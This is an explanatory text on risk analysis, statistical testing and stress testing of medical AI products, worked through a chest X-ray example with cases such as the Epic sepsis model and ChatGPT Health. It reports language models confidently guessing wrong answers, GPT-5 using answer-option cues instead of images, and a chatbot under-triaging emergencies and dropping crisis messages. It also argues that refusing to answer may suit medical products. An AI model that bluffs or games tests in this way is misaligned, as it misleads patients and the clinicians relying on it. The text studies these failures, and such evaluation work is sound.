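The developers record all this in a risk management file, in which an auditor should be able to trace any hazard from its discovery to the judgement of the remaining risk. Incomplete files often list a measure without evidence that anyone checked its effect. The developers repeat the work when they retrain the model, when a hospital buys new X-ray machines, or when someone reports that a patient's image was read too late.

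### The failure rate as a target

In classical engineering, designers can look up many failure probabilities. A designer who uses a relay, for example, enters its failure rate in the risk analysis and adds a second relay if the risk is too high. An untrained model has no such figure, because its failure rate will depend on the data the developers collect, the model they choose and where they set the threshold.

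For this reason, Nessler and colleagues treat the failure rate as a variable. The analysts decide how much harm they are prepared to accept and calculate the target failure rate from that. In 2023, Nessler and colleagues complained that no draft of the AI Act or its standards required this link between the risk analysis and the quality the model must reach.

The argument is convincing for the model's own errors, but it covers only one of the two factors in ISO 14971. The provider can decide how many collapsed lungs the software may miss, while the probability that a miss injures a patient depends on the disease and the hospital. The provider can only estimate this probability, and an error in the estimate makes the target wrong too. If the developers cannot reach the target, the provider has to add other measures, narrow the intended purpose or give up the product.

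### Deriving the requirements for the X-ray software

A hospital takes 50,000 chest X-rays a year, of which 1,000 show a collapsed lung. The provider assumes that one in 50 misses causes serious harm, and it accepts at most one such harm a year. Fifty misses would cause one harm on average, so the software may miss 50 of the 1,000 cases and must detect the other 950. The minimum sensitivity is therefore 95 per cent. In general,

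minimum sensitivity = 1 − H / (N × q)

where H is the accepted number of harms a year, N the number of true cases and q the share of misses that cause harm. Here H is 1, N is 1,000 and q is 1/50, which gives 1 − 1/20, or 95 per cent. A version with a sensitivity of 90 per cent would miss 100 patients a year and seriously harm about two of them, so the provider could not release it under this criterion.

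Requiring high sensitivity is not enough, because a program could achieve it by marking every image, which would make it useless. Nessler and colleagues also want minimum values for what an average user can fairly expect, such as a robotaxi driving towards the passenger's destination. The X-ray provider therefore adds a requirement that the software mark at most 10 per cent of the images without a collapsed lung. With 49,000 such images a year, that allows 4,900 false alarms. These and the 950 correct marks would give the radiologists about 16 marks a day, of which fewer than three would be correct on average.

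The 10 per cent limit is an assumption and may be generous. The calculation does not show that radiologists will still hurry when five marks in six are wrong. If they do not, the developers must add the harm from ignored marks back into the analysis. The two requirements also conflict, because a lower threshold catches more collapsed lungs but causes more false alarms. The developers need a model that can meet both requirements at the same threshold.

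The estimate of one in 50 is the weakest figure in the derivation. The following table shows how the requirement changes if the true share is different, and how many patients a product built for 95 per cent would then harm.

| Misses that cause serious harm | Misses allowed a year | Sensitivity required | Harms a year at 95% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 90% | 0.5 |
| 1 in 50 | 50 | 95% | 1 |
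| 1 in 25 | 25 | 97.5% | 2 |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 99% | 5 |

If the true share is one in ten, a product that exactly meets its requirement will seriously harm five patients a year. Testing the model cannot expose this error, because the model would still meet the developers' requirement. The provider can protect patients by using the cautious end of a range of estimates in the calculation, and by recording the assumption so that someone can compare it with real cases after release.

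The provider can also reduce the share of misses that cause harm. If a limit on overtaking brings unmarked images to a radiologist sooner and halves that share to one in 100, a sensitivity of 90 per cent satisfies the same criterion. But because this sensitivity allows twice as many misses, the provider should first show that the limit has this effect in a working hospital.

Doctors who make the estimate also need to know which harm to count. Some patients whose collapsed lung the software misses would have come to harm even in the old queue, where every image waited its turn. The doctors can count every serious harm after a miss, or only the harm that the software adds by letting other images overtake the missed one or by giving false reassurance. The second count gives a smaller share and therefore a weaker requirement. Either count is defensible if the file states which one the doctors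 used.

"At most one a year" needs the same care because the calculation limits only the average. If harms occur independently and average one a year, about one year in four will have two or more. To keep the chance of a second harm in any given year below 5 per cent, the provider can allow only 17 misses, which raises the required sensitivity to 98.3 per cent.

The required sensitivity also depends on the number of customers. If ten such hospitals buy the product and the provider still accepts only one harm a year in total, the product may miss at most 50 cases out of 10,000, which requires a sensitivity of 99.5 per cent. If the provider instead accepts one harm a year per hospital, or per thousand patients with the condition, the required sensitivity stays at 95 per cent, but the number of injured patients grows with sales. An auditor who finds only "one serious harm a year" in the file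 should ask which of these limits the provider meant.

### More controls where more is at stake

Few providers have the resources to examine every part of a product as closely as the part that might kill someone. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, therefore bases the required development work on the harm the software could cause. Since nobody can reliably predict how often a programming error will cause a failure, manufacturers have to assume that the software does fail and assess the consequences. Under the 2006 edition, as amended in 2015, they use this assessment to assign the software to one of three classes.

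| Class | If the software fails | Main development controls |
|---|---|---|
| A | It creates no hazardous situation, or measures outside the software keep the risk acceptable | Planning, written requirements, tests of the whole system |
| B | An unacceptable risk of injury remains, but not of serious injury | Also a documented architecture, and checks of the units and of how they work together |
| C | An unacceptable risk of death or serious injury remains | Also a detailed design for every unit and stricter criteria for accepting it |

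Class C is the safer choice for the X-ray provider's software. IEC 62304 allows measures outside the software to count, so the provider might argue for a low class because a radiologist reads every image, but the reading does not help a patient who dies before it takes place. The provider may still place a separate component, such as one that compiles monthly usage statistics, in class A if its failure cannot affect the queue.

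These classes suit written code better than learned models. A class C file may contain a detailed design for every function that loads and displays an X-ray, but no record of where the training images came from. For the model, the effort should go into the data, the derivation of the minimum requirements and the size of the test.

Auditors scale their work in a similar way. *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, an article in the accounting firm KPMG's magazine Compact, describes an audit in which the auditor sets the scope and criteria, then analyses the risks and uses the result to draw up a work programme. Its example is a fictional product that decides on loans. The criteria are fairness, reliability and security, because a wrong decision can shut a customer out of credit and the product handles sensitive data. According to the article, explanations are likely to matter more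 in such a product than in an entertainment product.

For the X-ray software, an auditor might spend days on missed cases and an hour on the monthly statistics. The work on missed cases could include recalculating the minimum sensitivity, questioning the doctors who supplied the one-in-50 figure and observing how the limit on overtaking works in practice. Compact acknowledges that choosing criteria case by case can make audits inconsistent, and recommends using recognised frameworks and being open about the choice of criteria.

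Scaling the effort to the risk also gives the provider a reason to rate its risks low, since a lower class means less work and a lighter audit. An auditor who adopts the provider's ratings will look least closely at the risks the provider has underestimated. The auditor should therefore examine the ratings before using them to divide up the work, and repeat the full analysis for a few of the hazards rated minor.

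## Checking performance on independent samples

The provider of the X-ray software derived a minimum sensitivity of 95 per cent from its risk analysis. To check whether the trained model reaches it, the provider can use a method that TÜV AUSTRIA and machine-learning researchers at Johannes Kepler University Linz have been developing since 2019. The product's developers set minimum performance requirements and define the application domain, which is the full range of inputs and conditions in which the product should work. The definition must be precise enough for someone to draw samples from the domain. A tester then checks the finished model against the requirements on independent random samples.

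Nessler and colleagues use the example of a kitchen knife to explain why the domain must be defined. The knife's makers tested it on apples, broccoli and watermelons. If it behaved like a learned model, it might still fail on one variety of apple, and on almost anything outside a kitchen, so nobody could say in general whether it works. A tester could estimate how often it fails when someone prepares a meal in a private household in Europe, but would probably get a different figure for households in China.

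### Defining the domain and the sampling plan

Schweighofer and colleagues divide the definition into three parts: a description of how the product's inputs arise in practice, the technical requirements for each input, and a sampling plan that an outsider could follow. For the X-ray software, the description might cover frontal chest X-rays of adults from fixed and portable machines in Austrian and German hospitals. The technical requirements would include file format, resolution and permitted exposure. The sampling plan might have a tester choose hospitals at random from both countries, list every suitable X-ray those hospitals took in one year, and draw one image per patient.

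Because the definition is in prose, people may disagree about whether a particular image belongs to the domain. Schweighofer and colleagues adapt an approach from product liability law, which judges a label by how an average consumer would understand it, and ask how an average informed user would understand the definition. An auditor could test the definition by showing it, with fifty borderline X-rays, to a few radiologists who had no part in the development. If they often disagree, the provider should reword the definition before anyone draws a sample.

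The sampling plan also determines what a performance figure means. In an example from Schweighofer and colleagues, a system looks for scratches in the paint of metal parts, 80 per cent of which are blue and 20 per cent red. A tester can draw parts at random from production or draw equal numbers of each colour. The following table shows the accuracy of three possible models under each plan.

| Correct on blue parts | Correct on red parts | Accuracy, random sample | Accuracy, equal numbers |
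|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| 100% | 60% | 92% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A model can be 80 per cent accurate on a random sample and still misjudge every red part. If the sample has equal numbers of red and other parts, a model that scores 80 per cent must get at least 60 per cent of the red parts right. Equal numbers are not necessarily better, though, because if the factory rarely paints a part red, they give red parts far more weight than they have in production. Without the sampling plan, a buyer who reads "80 per cent accurate" cannot tell whether the model might misjudge every red part.

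The X-ray provider could mislead hospitals in the same way without stating anything false. If the model exactly meets its two requirements, only about one mark in six is correct in a hospital where 2 per cent of images show a collapsed lung. In a test where half the images show one, about nine marks in ten would be correct. The sensitivity is the same in both cases, so a tester may collect extra images of collapsed lungs to measure it. The tester should not use that sample to tell radiologists how far they can rely on a mark.

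### Choosing what to measure

A requirement protects people only if it limits the kind of error that could harm them. General rankings of AI models are a poor guide to how models perform on such errors. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI's language model GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second overall in November 2026, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. But at its maximum effort setting, it guessed on 59 per cent of the factual questions it could not answer correctly.

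The testing firm calls this figure the hallucination rate. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define it as

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

where i is the number of wrong answers, p the number of partly correct ones and a the number of questions that the model declined to answer. Correct answers do not enter the formula, so 59 per cent is not the share of all questions that Astra got wrong. If a model with this rate answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, it would give wrong answers to about 24. A model can rank high overall despite frequent guessing because Artificial Analysis (2026) gives the avoidance of such guesses only 5 per cent of the weight in its index. Most of the rest goes to coding, science and office work.

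Ranking models by accuracy alone rewards guessing, because a guess may be right and a wrong answer scores no lower than an admission of ignorance. When Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models in 2025, GPT-5 answered 39 per cent of the questions correctly and Claude 4.1 Opus 36 per cent. But GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 81 per cent of the questions it did not answer correctly, its hallucination rate. That is about 49 per cent of all the questions, against about 31 per cent for Claude. Claude ranked first on an index that subtracts wrong answers from correct ones.

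A buyer should choose among these rankings according to the consequences of a wrong answer. A wrong answer does little harm to a novelist asking for plot ideas, but it may harm a patient when a pharmacist asks about a dose. A provider of software for pharmacists should therefore limit the number of wrong answers. It should also require a minimum number of correct ones, because otherwise a model that declined every question would meet the requirement. Such a model would have scored zero on the index of Jackson and colleagues and ranked fourth among the 36.

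In their audits, Schweighofer and colleagues have met developers who reported accuracy but not precision (the share of marks that are correct) or recall (another name for sensitivity). In the X-ray example, sensitivity does not capture all the harm, because delays also harm patients. An ordinary test counts a case as detected even if the software takes twenty minutes to mark the image. The provider could instead count a case as detected only if the image reaches the front of the queue within two minutes.

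### Testing against the requirement

Suppose that a model has to be more than 90 per cent accurate and gets 94 of 100 test cases right. A model that is only 90 per cent accurate might do as well by luck. To find out how easily, the tester assumes that the true accuracy is exactly 90 per cent and calculates the probability of at least 94 correct answers. For x correct answers out of n and a required accuracy r, the exact binomial test gives

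p = Σ C(n, k) · rᵏ · (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from x to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of n. Statisticians call the result the p-value, and by convention the model passes if it is below 0.05.

In this example from Schweighofer and colleagues, the p-value is 0.117, so 94 correct answers out of 100 are not enough. With 188 out of 200, the model has the same observed accuracy but a p-value of 0.032, so it passes. The tester can also express the result as a lower confidence bound on the true accuracy. This bound is 88.5 per cent for the small sample and 90.4 per cent for the large one.

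The X-ray provider can apply the same test to its minimum sensitivity of 95 per cent, using only images that show a collapsed lung. If the software detects 194 of 200 cases, its observed sensitivity is 97 per cent, but the p-value is 0.124, so the provider has not established its claim. If it detects 388 of 400, the observed sensitivity is the same, but the p-value is 0.036 and the software passes. One more miss would have raised the p-value to 0.061.

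A p-value of 0.036 means that a model with a sensitivity of exactly 95 per cent would do at least this well in about one test in 28. It does not mean that there is a 3.6 per cent chance that the model is unfit. Failing the test does not prove that a model is unfit, because the sample may have been too small to show that it is good. The next table gives the chance that a model with a true sensitivity of 97 per cent passes, and the number of X-rays the tester has to collect if 2 per cent show a collapsed lung.

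| Collapsed lungs in the test | Most misses allowed | Chance that the 97% model passes | X-rays to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 17% | 2,950 |
| 200 | 4 | 28% | 10,000 |
| 400 | 12 | 58% | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 38 | 94% | 50,000 |

The 3/n rule applies to the clean run, shown in the row without misses. The table also shows that a good model often fails when the sample is small, while an unfit model has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing at any sample size, as long as the tester keeps to the limit of 0.05. With 400 cases, a model comfortably above the requirement would still fail about four times in ten. Schweighofer and colleagues note that lowering the limit to guard against false passes makes false failures more likely. Reducing both requires a larger sample or a better model.

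The formula assumes that the cases are independent. Two images of the same patient are not independent, and images from one hospital resemble each other because the same staff took them on the same machines. Four hundred cases from a single hospital can therefore support a claim about that hospital, but they provide little support for a claim about every customer. If the sampling plan includes several hospitals, the tester needs a version of the test that accounts for the similarity between images from the same hospital, and usually needs more cases.

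### Testing again after a failure

Developers whose model fails will usually improve it and try again. Suppose they produce ten versions, all slightly below the required sensitivity, and test each on its own sample with a 5 per cent chance of a false pass. The chance that all ten fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, so the chance that at least one unfit version passes is about 40 per cent. If the provider releases that version and files only its test report, an auditor will see a single properly conducted test. The auditor should therefore ask for a record of every test, including those the model failed.

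The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With ten attempts, each version has to reach a p-value of 0.005 instead of 0.05, and the chance of any false pass stays below 5 per cent. In a test with 400 cases, a version can miss at most nine collapsed lungs and still pass, instead of twelve. The developers have to decide on the number of attempts beforehand, and a large number makes each test very hard to pass.

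For a product that changes over several years, Schweighofer and colleagues propose methods that test the versions in order. In fixed sequence testing, each version is tested at the full 5 per cent limit as long as all earlier versions have passed, but after one failure no later version can pass. The fallback procedure divides the limit among the versions, so later ones can still pass after a failure. The provider might assign 3 per cent to the original version and 1 per cent to each of two updates. If the original passes, its 3 per cent is added to the next version's 1 per cent, giving a limit of 4 per cent. If the original fails, the next version has to pass at 1 per cent.

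Schweighofer and colleagues also want a correction when a tester checks several requirements on the same data. This is stricter than necessary if the product must meet all of them before release. For example, a version that violates the limit on false alarms has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing that test, so its chance of passing every test is also at most 5 per cent. Correcting anyway would mostly reject more good models. The correction is needed when one success among many is enough, such as when a provider tries ten versions and releases whichever passes.

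None of these methods helps if developers look at the test images their model missed and train the next version to recognise them. They have then turned the test data into training data and need a new sample.

### How developers spoil their results

A similar mixing of test and training data often happens by accident, which machine-learning engineers call data leakage. The auditors at TÜV AUSTRIA found images from the same video sequence in both the training and the test data. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so a model can do well on such a test by memorizing its training images. Duplicate images have the same effect. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, the first edition of the company's catalogue, also lists wrong oversampling as a pitfall. Developers may copy rare cases so that these appear more often in training, and if they do this before dividing the data, copies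 of the same image can end up in both sets.

Medical images need particular care because a patient can have several. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a pneumonia detection model that Rajpurkar presented in 2017. The developers randomly divided 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients into 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for validation. Many patients therefore had images in both sets, and the model learned to recognise features of individual patients. When the developers later put all of each patient's images in the same set, the model's performance fell. The X-ray provider also has to divide its data by patient, and an auditor can check this by looking for patient numbers that appear in both sets.

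Leakage can also occur when developers process the data before dividing them into training and test sets. For example, they may adjust the brightness of every X-ray by the average of the whole collection, or use the whole collection to choose which measurements the model receives. In both cases, information from the test images affects the model. Using a shared average may distort the results only slightly, but choosing measurements this way can make a poor model look good. Developers can avoid both problems by dividing the data first and using only the training set for all such calculations.

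A different problem arises when the examples for each answer come from different sources. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a model that identifies birds by their calls. If the recordings of one species are in a compressed audio format and those of another are not, the model may learn to tell the formats apart. It will then do well on test recordings from the same sources but fail in a forest. The same could happen in the X-ray example if most images of collapsed lungs came from a specialist clinic and most of the others from a general hospital. A test at a third hospital would probably expose the problem, but comparing patient numbers would not.

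The auditors also found tests that left out part of the domain. One product was meant for all of Europe, but its developers had trained and tested it only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. In another case, developers had imitated certain operating conditions by applying filters to ordinary images instead of taking photographs under those conditions. Such tests may be free of leakage and statistically correct, but they support a claim about a smaller domain than the provider advertises. The provider can then narrow the claim or collect the missing data.

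Test sets were also often too small to support confident conclusions. This does the most harm when developers skip the statistical test and report only the observed percentage. After six misses in 200 cases, they then advertise "97 per cent sensitivity" in a brochure, although the result does not establish even 95 per cent.

Schweighofer and colleagues suggest that auditors who suspect leakage in tabular data train a model on one feature at a time. If a single feature gives very high accuracy, it may indirectly contain the answer. They also advise scepticism towards any result that seems too good to be true.

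### The dispute over fixed test sets

Nessler and colleagues want testers to draw their samples at random after the developers have finished training the model. They consider it a fallacy that a public body could collect a few thousand carefully labelled X-rays once and test every product on them, even though this would save providers money and let hospitals compare the results directly. Fixed public test sets work well for researchers who compare training methods under equal conditions. But a certificate is worth money, so providers would have a strong motive to tune their models to the test. Even without deliberate cheating, nobody could rule out that knowledge of the images had reached the training process, for instance through engineers who remembered which kinds of case had caused trouble.

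Companies that rank language models have had to deal with the same incentive. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of private test sets in its index to 40 per cent, explicitly to prevent gaming, and in October it raised the share of the index based on private tests or withheld answers to 60 per cent. Secrecy makes it harder to train a model on the questions, but a company that submits one version after another still learns from the scores which changes helped, so the questions are not a fresh sample for its later versions.

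The practical objection to fresh samples is the work of labelling them. If two radiologists each spent a minute on every image in a test of 20,000 X-rays with 400 collapsed lungs, they would need almost 670 hours in total. Schweighofer and colleagues acknowledge this problem when they discuss monitoring, and note that in drug development a single label may require a laboratory experiment. They add that developers often build a model to avoid this work. Requiring new samples before every update could also lead a provider to delay useful improvements.

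An easier way to find cases is to search the hospitals' existing reports for diagnoses of a collapsed lung. But this leaves out the cases that radiologists overlooked, which are probably faint and hard for the model to detect too, so the measured sensitivity would be too high. The tester can estimate the size of this error by having radiologists re-read a random sample of the images reported as clear.

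Nessler and colleagues answer that the effort is inevitable for many applications, but they allow testers to reduce it if a precise mathematical argument justifies doing so. A tester may use some synthetic samples, or draw critical cases more often than they occur and adjust the result. Suppose that a quarter of all collapsed lungs appear on images from portable machines, and that the tester takes 200 cases from portable and 200 from fixed machines. If the model detects 176 of the portable cases and 196 of the fixed ones, it has detected 93 per cent of the sample. Weighted by how often each kind occurs, its estimated sensitivity is 95.5 per cent. The simple binomial test no longer applies to the weighted figure, and an estimate so close to 95 per cent would not show that the model meets the requirement anyway.

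The argument against a permanent public test set is convincing for the X-ray software, but testers do not need to collect new images for every test. An independent body could keep a large pool of labelled images that developers cannot access, draw a random sample for each test and then retire those images. It would have to add recent images regularly, exclude patients whose images the provider had used for training, and count each provider's attempts. Several providers could share the cost of labelling. The pool would still contain few examples of the rarest conditions, so testers would have to search for those deliberately.

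## Stress testing under difficult and changed conditions

The X-ray software that detected 388 of 400 collapsed lungs passed its test, which required a sensitivity of at least 95 per cent. Suppose that 360 of the images came from fixed machines in the radiology department and 40 from portable machines at the bedside, and that the software detected 356 of the first group and 32 of the second. Its sensitivity would then be almost 99 per cent for most patients, but 80 per cent for those too ill to leave their beds.

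Chance is unlikely to explain this result, because a model that detects 95 per cent of collapsed lungs on bedside images would miss eight or more out of 40 less than once in a thousand tests. The difference also undermines the provider's risk analysis. In a hospital with 1,000 collapsed lungs a year, 100 of them on bedside images, the software would miss about 10 standard cases and 20 bedside cases. If one in 50 standard misses and one in ten bedside misses seriously harm a patient, the software causes about 2.2 serious harms a year, compared with the one the provider had accepted.

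Testers look for such weaknesses with stress tests, which use rare, degraded, changed or hostile conditions. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026) tested Fujifilm's CXR-AID software on X-rays of emergency and intensive-care patients lying on their backs. They used CT scans taken within six hours to establish which lungs had collapsed. The software's sensitivity was 61 per cent. It found 97 per cent of the large collapses, which usually need a chest drain, and 45 per cent of the small ones, which doctors can often leave alone.

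The images were also hard for specialists. Three of them read selections of the images without the software and detected 66 per cent of the collapsed lungs. The software did worse when the patient's body was turned to one side, although only 15 of the 114 collapsed lungs came from such images. Chest drains were about as common in the cases it found as in those it missed, so there was no sign that it was detecting the drain instead of the collapsed lung.

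### Designing the test

A tester can take most of the conditions from the hazard list in the risk management file. For the X-ray software, these include faint images from portable machines, X-rays of children, and images arriving faster than the computer can score them. Before testing, the tester and the provider write down what counts as a pass for each condition. Otherwise the provider can see a sensitivity of 80 per cent and decide afterwards that it is good enough for such difficult images.

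The pass criterion depends on whether the condition belongs to the application domain. Bedside images do, so the software has to meet a minimum sensitivity on them, and the higher risk to these patients may justify a stricter minimum than for other images. Children's X-rays lie outside the domain, so the software should reject them or warn the user. Schweighofer and colleagues require providers to define such out-of-domain scenarios explicitly, draw test samples from each and state what the product does when it recognises one. A tester then needs to measure how many children's X-rays the software wrongly accepts and how many valid images it wrongly rejects. Wrongly rejected images must be counted because the software could otherwise achieve high sensitivity by rejecting every difficult bedside image.

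Testers begin by changing one condition at a time, because if they changed three at once and performance fell, they could not tell which change caused it. They then try combinations. The software might lose 2 percentage points of sensitivity on faint images and 3 when the patient is turned, but 15 when both occur. Six conditions that can each be present or absent give 64 combinations, and few providers could collect enough images for all of them. Testers can instead cover all 15 pairs and use the hazard list to choose larger combinations, such as a faint image of a turned patient during a busy night.

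When a condition varies by degree, the tester gradually makes it worse and records the point at which performance falls below the required minimum. For example, if sensitivity stays above the minimum until exposure falls 30 per cent below normal, the provider can make the software reject images exposed below that level or state the limit in the instructions. The software would have passed a single test at 20 per cent below normal, but the result would not have shown how close the limit was.

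### Subgroups and identical test scores

The bedside figure came from dividing an existing sample into subgroups, which is the kind of stress test that takes the least work. Testers can divide the X-rays by machine, hospital, size of the collapse or age of the patient, and can use the same method to check fairness between groups of people. But small subgroups give imprecise results. With 32 of 40 cases detected, the true bedside sensitivity could plausibly lie between 64 and 91 per cent.

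When a tester checks many subgroups, some will also look weak by chance, just as some versions pass by chance when many are tested. The tester should name the important subgroups in advance and treat an unexpected weakness in any other subgroup as a reason to collect new images of that kind.

Ordinary test scores are insufficient because models that score alike on them can perform differently under harder conditions. The main historical source on this problem is *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), in which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image-recognition model on the same data with the same settings, varying only the random numbers used in training. All the copies recognised about 76 per cent of ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images,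 the average fell to about 20 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary images gave almost no indication of how well it would do on the pixelated ones.

Their explanation is that the training data leave the model underspecified. Many sets of weights solve the training task equally well, and which one the developers get depends on chance. A flaw in the data, such as chest drains in most images of collapsed lungs, would instead cause much the same errors in every copy. The effect also appeared in medical models. Ten versions of a model for diabetic eye disease performed similarly on ordinary test images but differed more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

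A provider who retrains the X-ray model therefore cannot reuse the old stress-test results, even if the new version has the same overall sensitivity. Because retrained versions vary, the developers could train ten and choose the one that does best on bedside images. They would then need fresh bedside images for the final test.

### New hospitals and later years

Testers can also test a finished product at a site its developers did not use. A well-known early case is the Epic Sepsis Model, developed by Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software. Hundreds of US hospitals used the model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a patient who develops sepsis higher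 than one who does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researchers found an AUC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis prediction model, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the threshold they examined, the model raised an alert in 18 per cent of hospital stays but missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis.

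The researchers changed the definition of sepsis as well as the hospital. Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on a definition of little clinical use. So the fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 does not isolate the effect of moving to Michigan. A tester would have to apply the same definition in both places to measure that effect.

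Later work found that the Epic sepsis model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*).

Epic released a new version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits and admissions at four US health systems that had made this adjustment. The new version performed better, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, but the health systems needed different alert thresholds. To detect 60 per cent of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 on a scale of 100 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37, so Michigan would have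 missed more cases if it had used Emory's threshold.

The figures also leave out some of the hardest patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, which excluded 10 to 30 per cent of sepsis cases, depending on the site. An auditor who wants to know how the product performs in an emergency department would have to ask about those cases separately.

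The X-ray provider can run a similar test by choosing two hospitals that supplied no training images and setting the threshold before seeing their results. To test for changes over time, the developers can train on older images and test on the most recent year. This only shows how well the model performs under changes that have already happened, so the developers need to monitor it in use to detect the effects of later ones.

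### Changing one input on purpose

Comparing hospitals rarely isolates a cause, because patients, machines and staff all differ. Testers can learn more by altering a single image and comparing the scores before and after. The score for a collapsed lung should hardly change when they digitally remove a chest drain, but it should fall when they cover the part of the image that shows air around the lung. A model that responds to the drain would fail both tests, even if its sensitivity on the original images was excellent.

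Microsoft researchers Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) applied this approach in *The Illusion of Readiness*. They tested six general AI models, including GPT-5, on image-based quiz questions from medical journals. They selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed no one could answer without the image. Each question had five possible answers, so guessing would get about 20 per cent right. GPT-5 scored 66 per cent with the images and 38 per cent without them. It may have remembered published questions or learned which diagnoses tend to be correct in such quizzes.

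Further changes to the same questions support this explanation. When the researchers removed the images and replaced all four wrong answers with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score fell to 20 per cent, which suggests it had been using the familiar wrong answers as clues. Shuffling the order of the answers, which should make no difference, lowered its score without images from 38 to 32 per cent. With images, the score rose from 66 to 71 per cent, a small change that may be due to chance.

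In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in 40 questions with one that made a different answer correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83 to 52 per cent. They conclude that the models rely on learned links between images and answers, but concede that some of the new images may simply have been harder to interpret. A panel of doctors answering both versions could have distinguished between the two explanations.

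GPT-4o, an older model, scored 3 per cent on the 175 questions without images because it usually refused to answer. This was the worst result among the leading models under the ordinary scoring rule, but arguably the best for a medical product. A tester who had set the pass criterion beforehand would have counted a refusal as correct.

### Degraded inputs, failed components and heavy load

Real equipment produces damaged and incomplete data, so testers deliberately include such data in their tests. They can add noise to X-rays, cut off the edge of the lung or reduce the resolution. Software filters make this easy, but testers should compare the results with those from at least a few dozen genuine poor-quality images.

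The Australian government's *Statement 28*, part of its rules for public bodies that use AI, extends such tests to the whole system. Agencies must measure response times under various loads, introduce faults deliberately, and test reliability over long periods, with unusual cases and under extreme conditions. For the X-ray software, a tester could disconnect the network halfway through a transfer, fill the disk or stop the scoring program. The danger is that an image the software never scored will look the same in the queue as one it scored and did not mark. The software would pass the test if it raised an alarm or visibly labelled the image "not scored".

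Heavy load can cause harm even if every score is correct. If the computer takes three seconds per image and 600 images arrive together after a network failure, the last one waits half an hour for its score, so the system cannot meet a requirement to move urgent images forward within two minutes. Testing the model on stored images would not reveal this delay, because such a test doesn't measure how long newly arriving images wait.

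### Simulating rare events

Some conditions are so rare that a provider cannot collect enough examples. A collapsed lung is extremely dangerous in a patient whose other lung has been removed, but even a large hospital may see very few cases. Developers can create hundreds of test cases by drawing a collapsed lung into X-rays of patients with only one lung, or by having an image-generating model produce it.

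This method is limited because the simulated cases contain only what the developers know about the disease. The drawn collapse may have sharper edges than a real one, which would make it easy to detect, or the model may respond to traces left by the editing software. Testers can check whether radiologists can tell simulated images from real ones and whether the model gives both similar scores. But the simulation is needed because real cases are scarce, so this comparison is imprecise. If the model detects nine out of ten real cases, for example, its true sensitivity on such cases could be anywhere from about 55 to almost 100 per cent.

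A simulation is therefore better for finding faults than for ruling them out. If the software misses most of the simulated cases, the provider has good reason to investigate. If it detects 490 of 500 and the provider reports a sensitivity of 98 per cent for this group of patients, the file should also state that the cases were artificial. The result also doesn't measure how often such patients arrive.

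### Products built on language models

A language model accepts almost any text, so testers have far more conditions to choose from. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on how urgently to see a doctor. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 60 descriptions of patients, varying four details in each: race, sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family played down the symptoms. This gave 16 versions of each description and 960 answers in total.

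In 33 of 64 answers about emergencies, the product advised patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. This is a serious failure, but the error rate of 52 per cent depends on which illnesses the researchers chose and does not apply to emergencies in general. All 64 answers concerned either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test with 128 answers about four textbook emergencies, including stroke, the product made no such error. Combining the two sets would give an error rate of 17 per cent, which has the same limitation.

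In one controlled comparison, a patient described thoughts of taking a lot of pills. The product displayed a message about crisis help in all 16 versions without laboratory results, but in none of the 16 that added normal results. This fault is harder to dispute, because normal blood values do not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous.

Judging by its title, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, found fewer grounds for concern in a similar test of another product, which is made for physicians. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. As with the bedside X-rays, the results were worse for the patients in most danger. The chatbots recommended too little urgency in 8 to 22 per cent of answers about high-risk cases,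 compared with 5 to 13 per cent of all answers.

#### How the question is put

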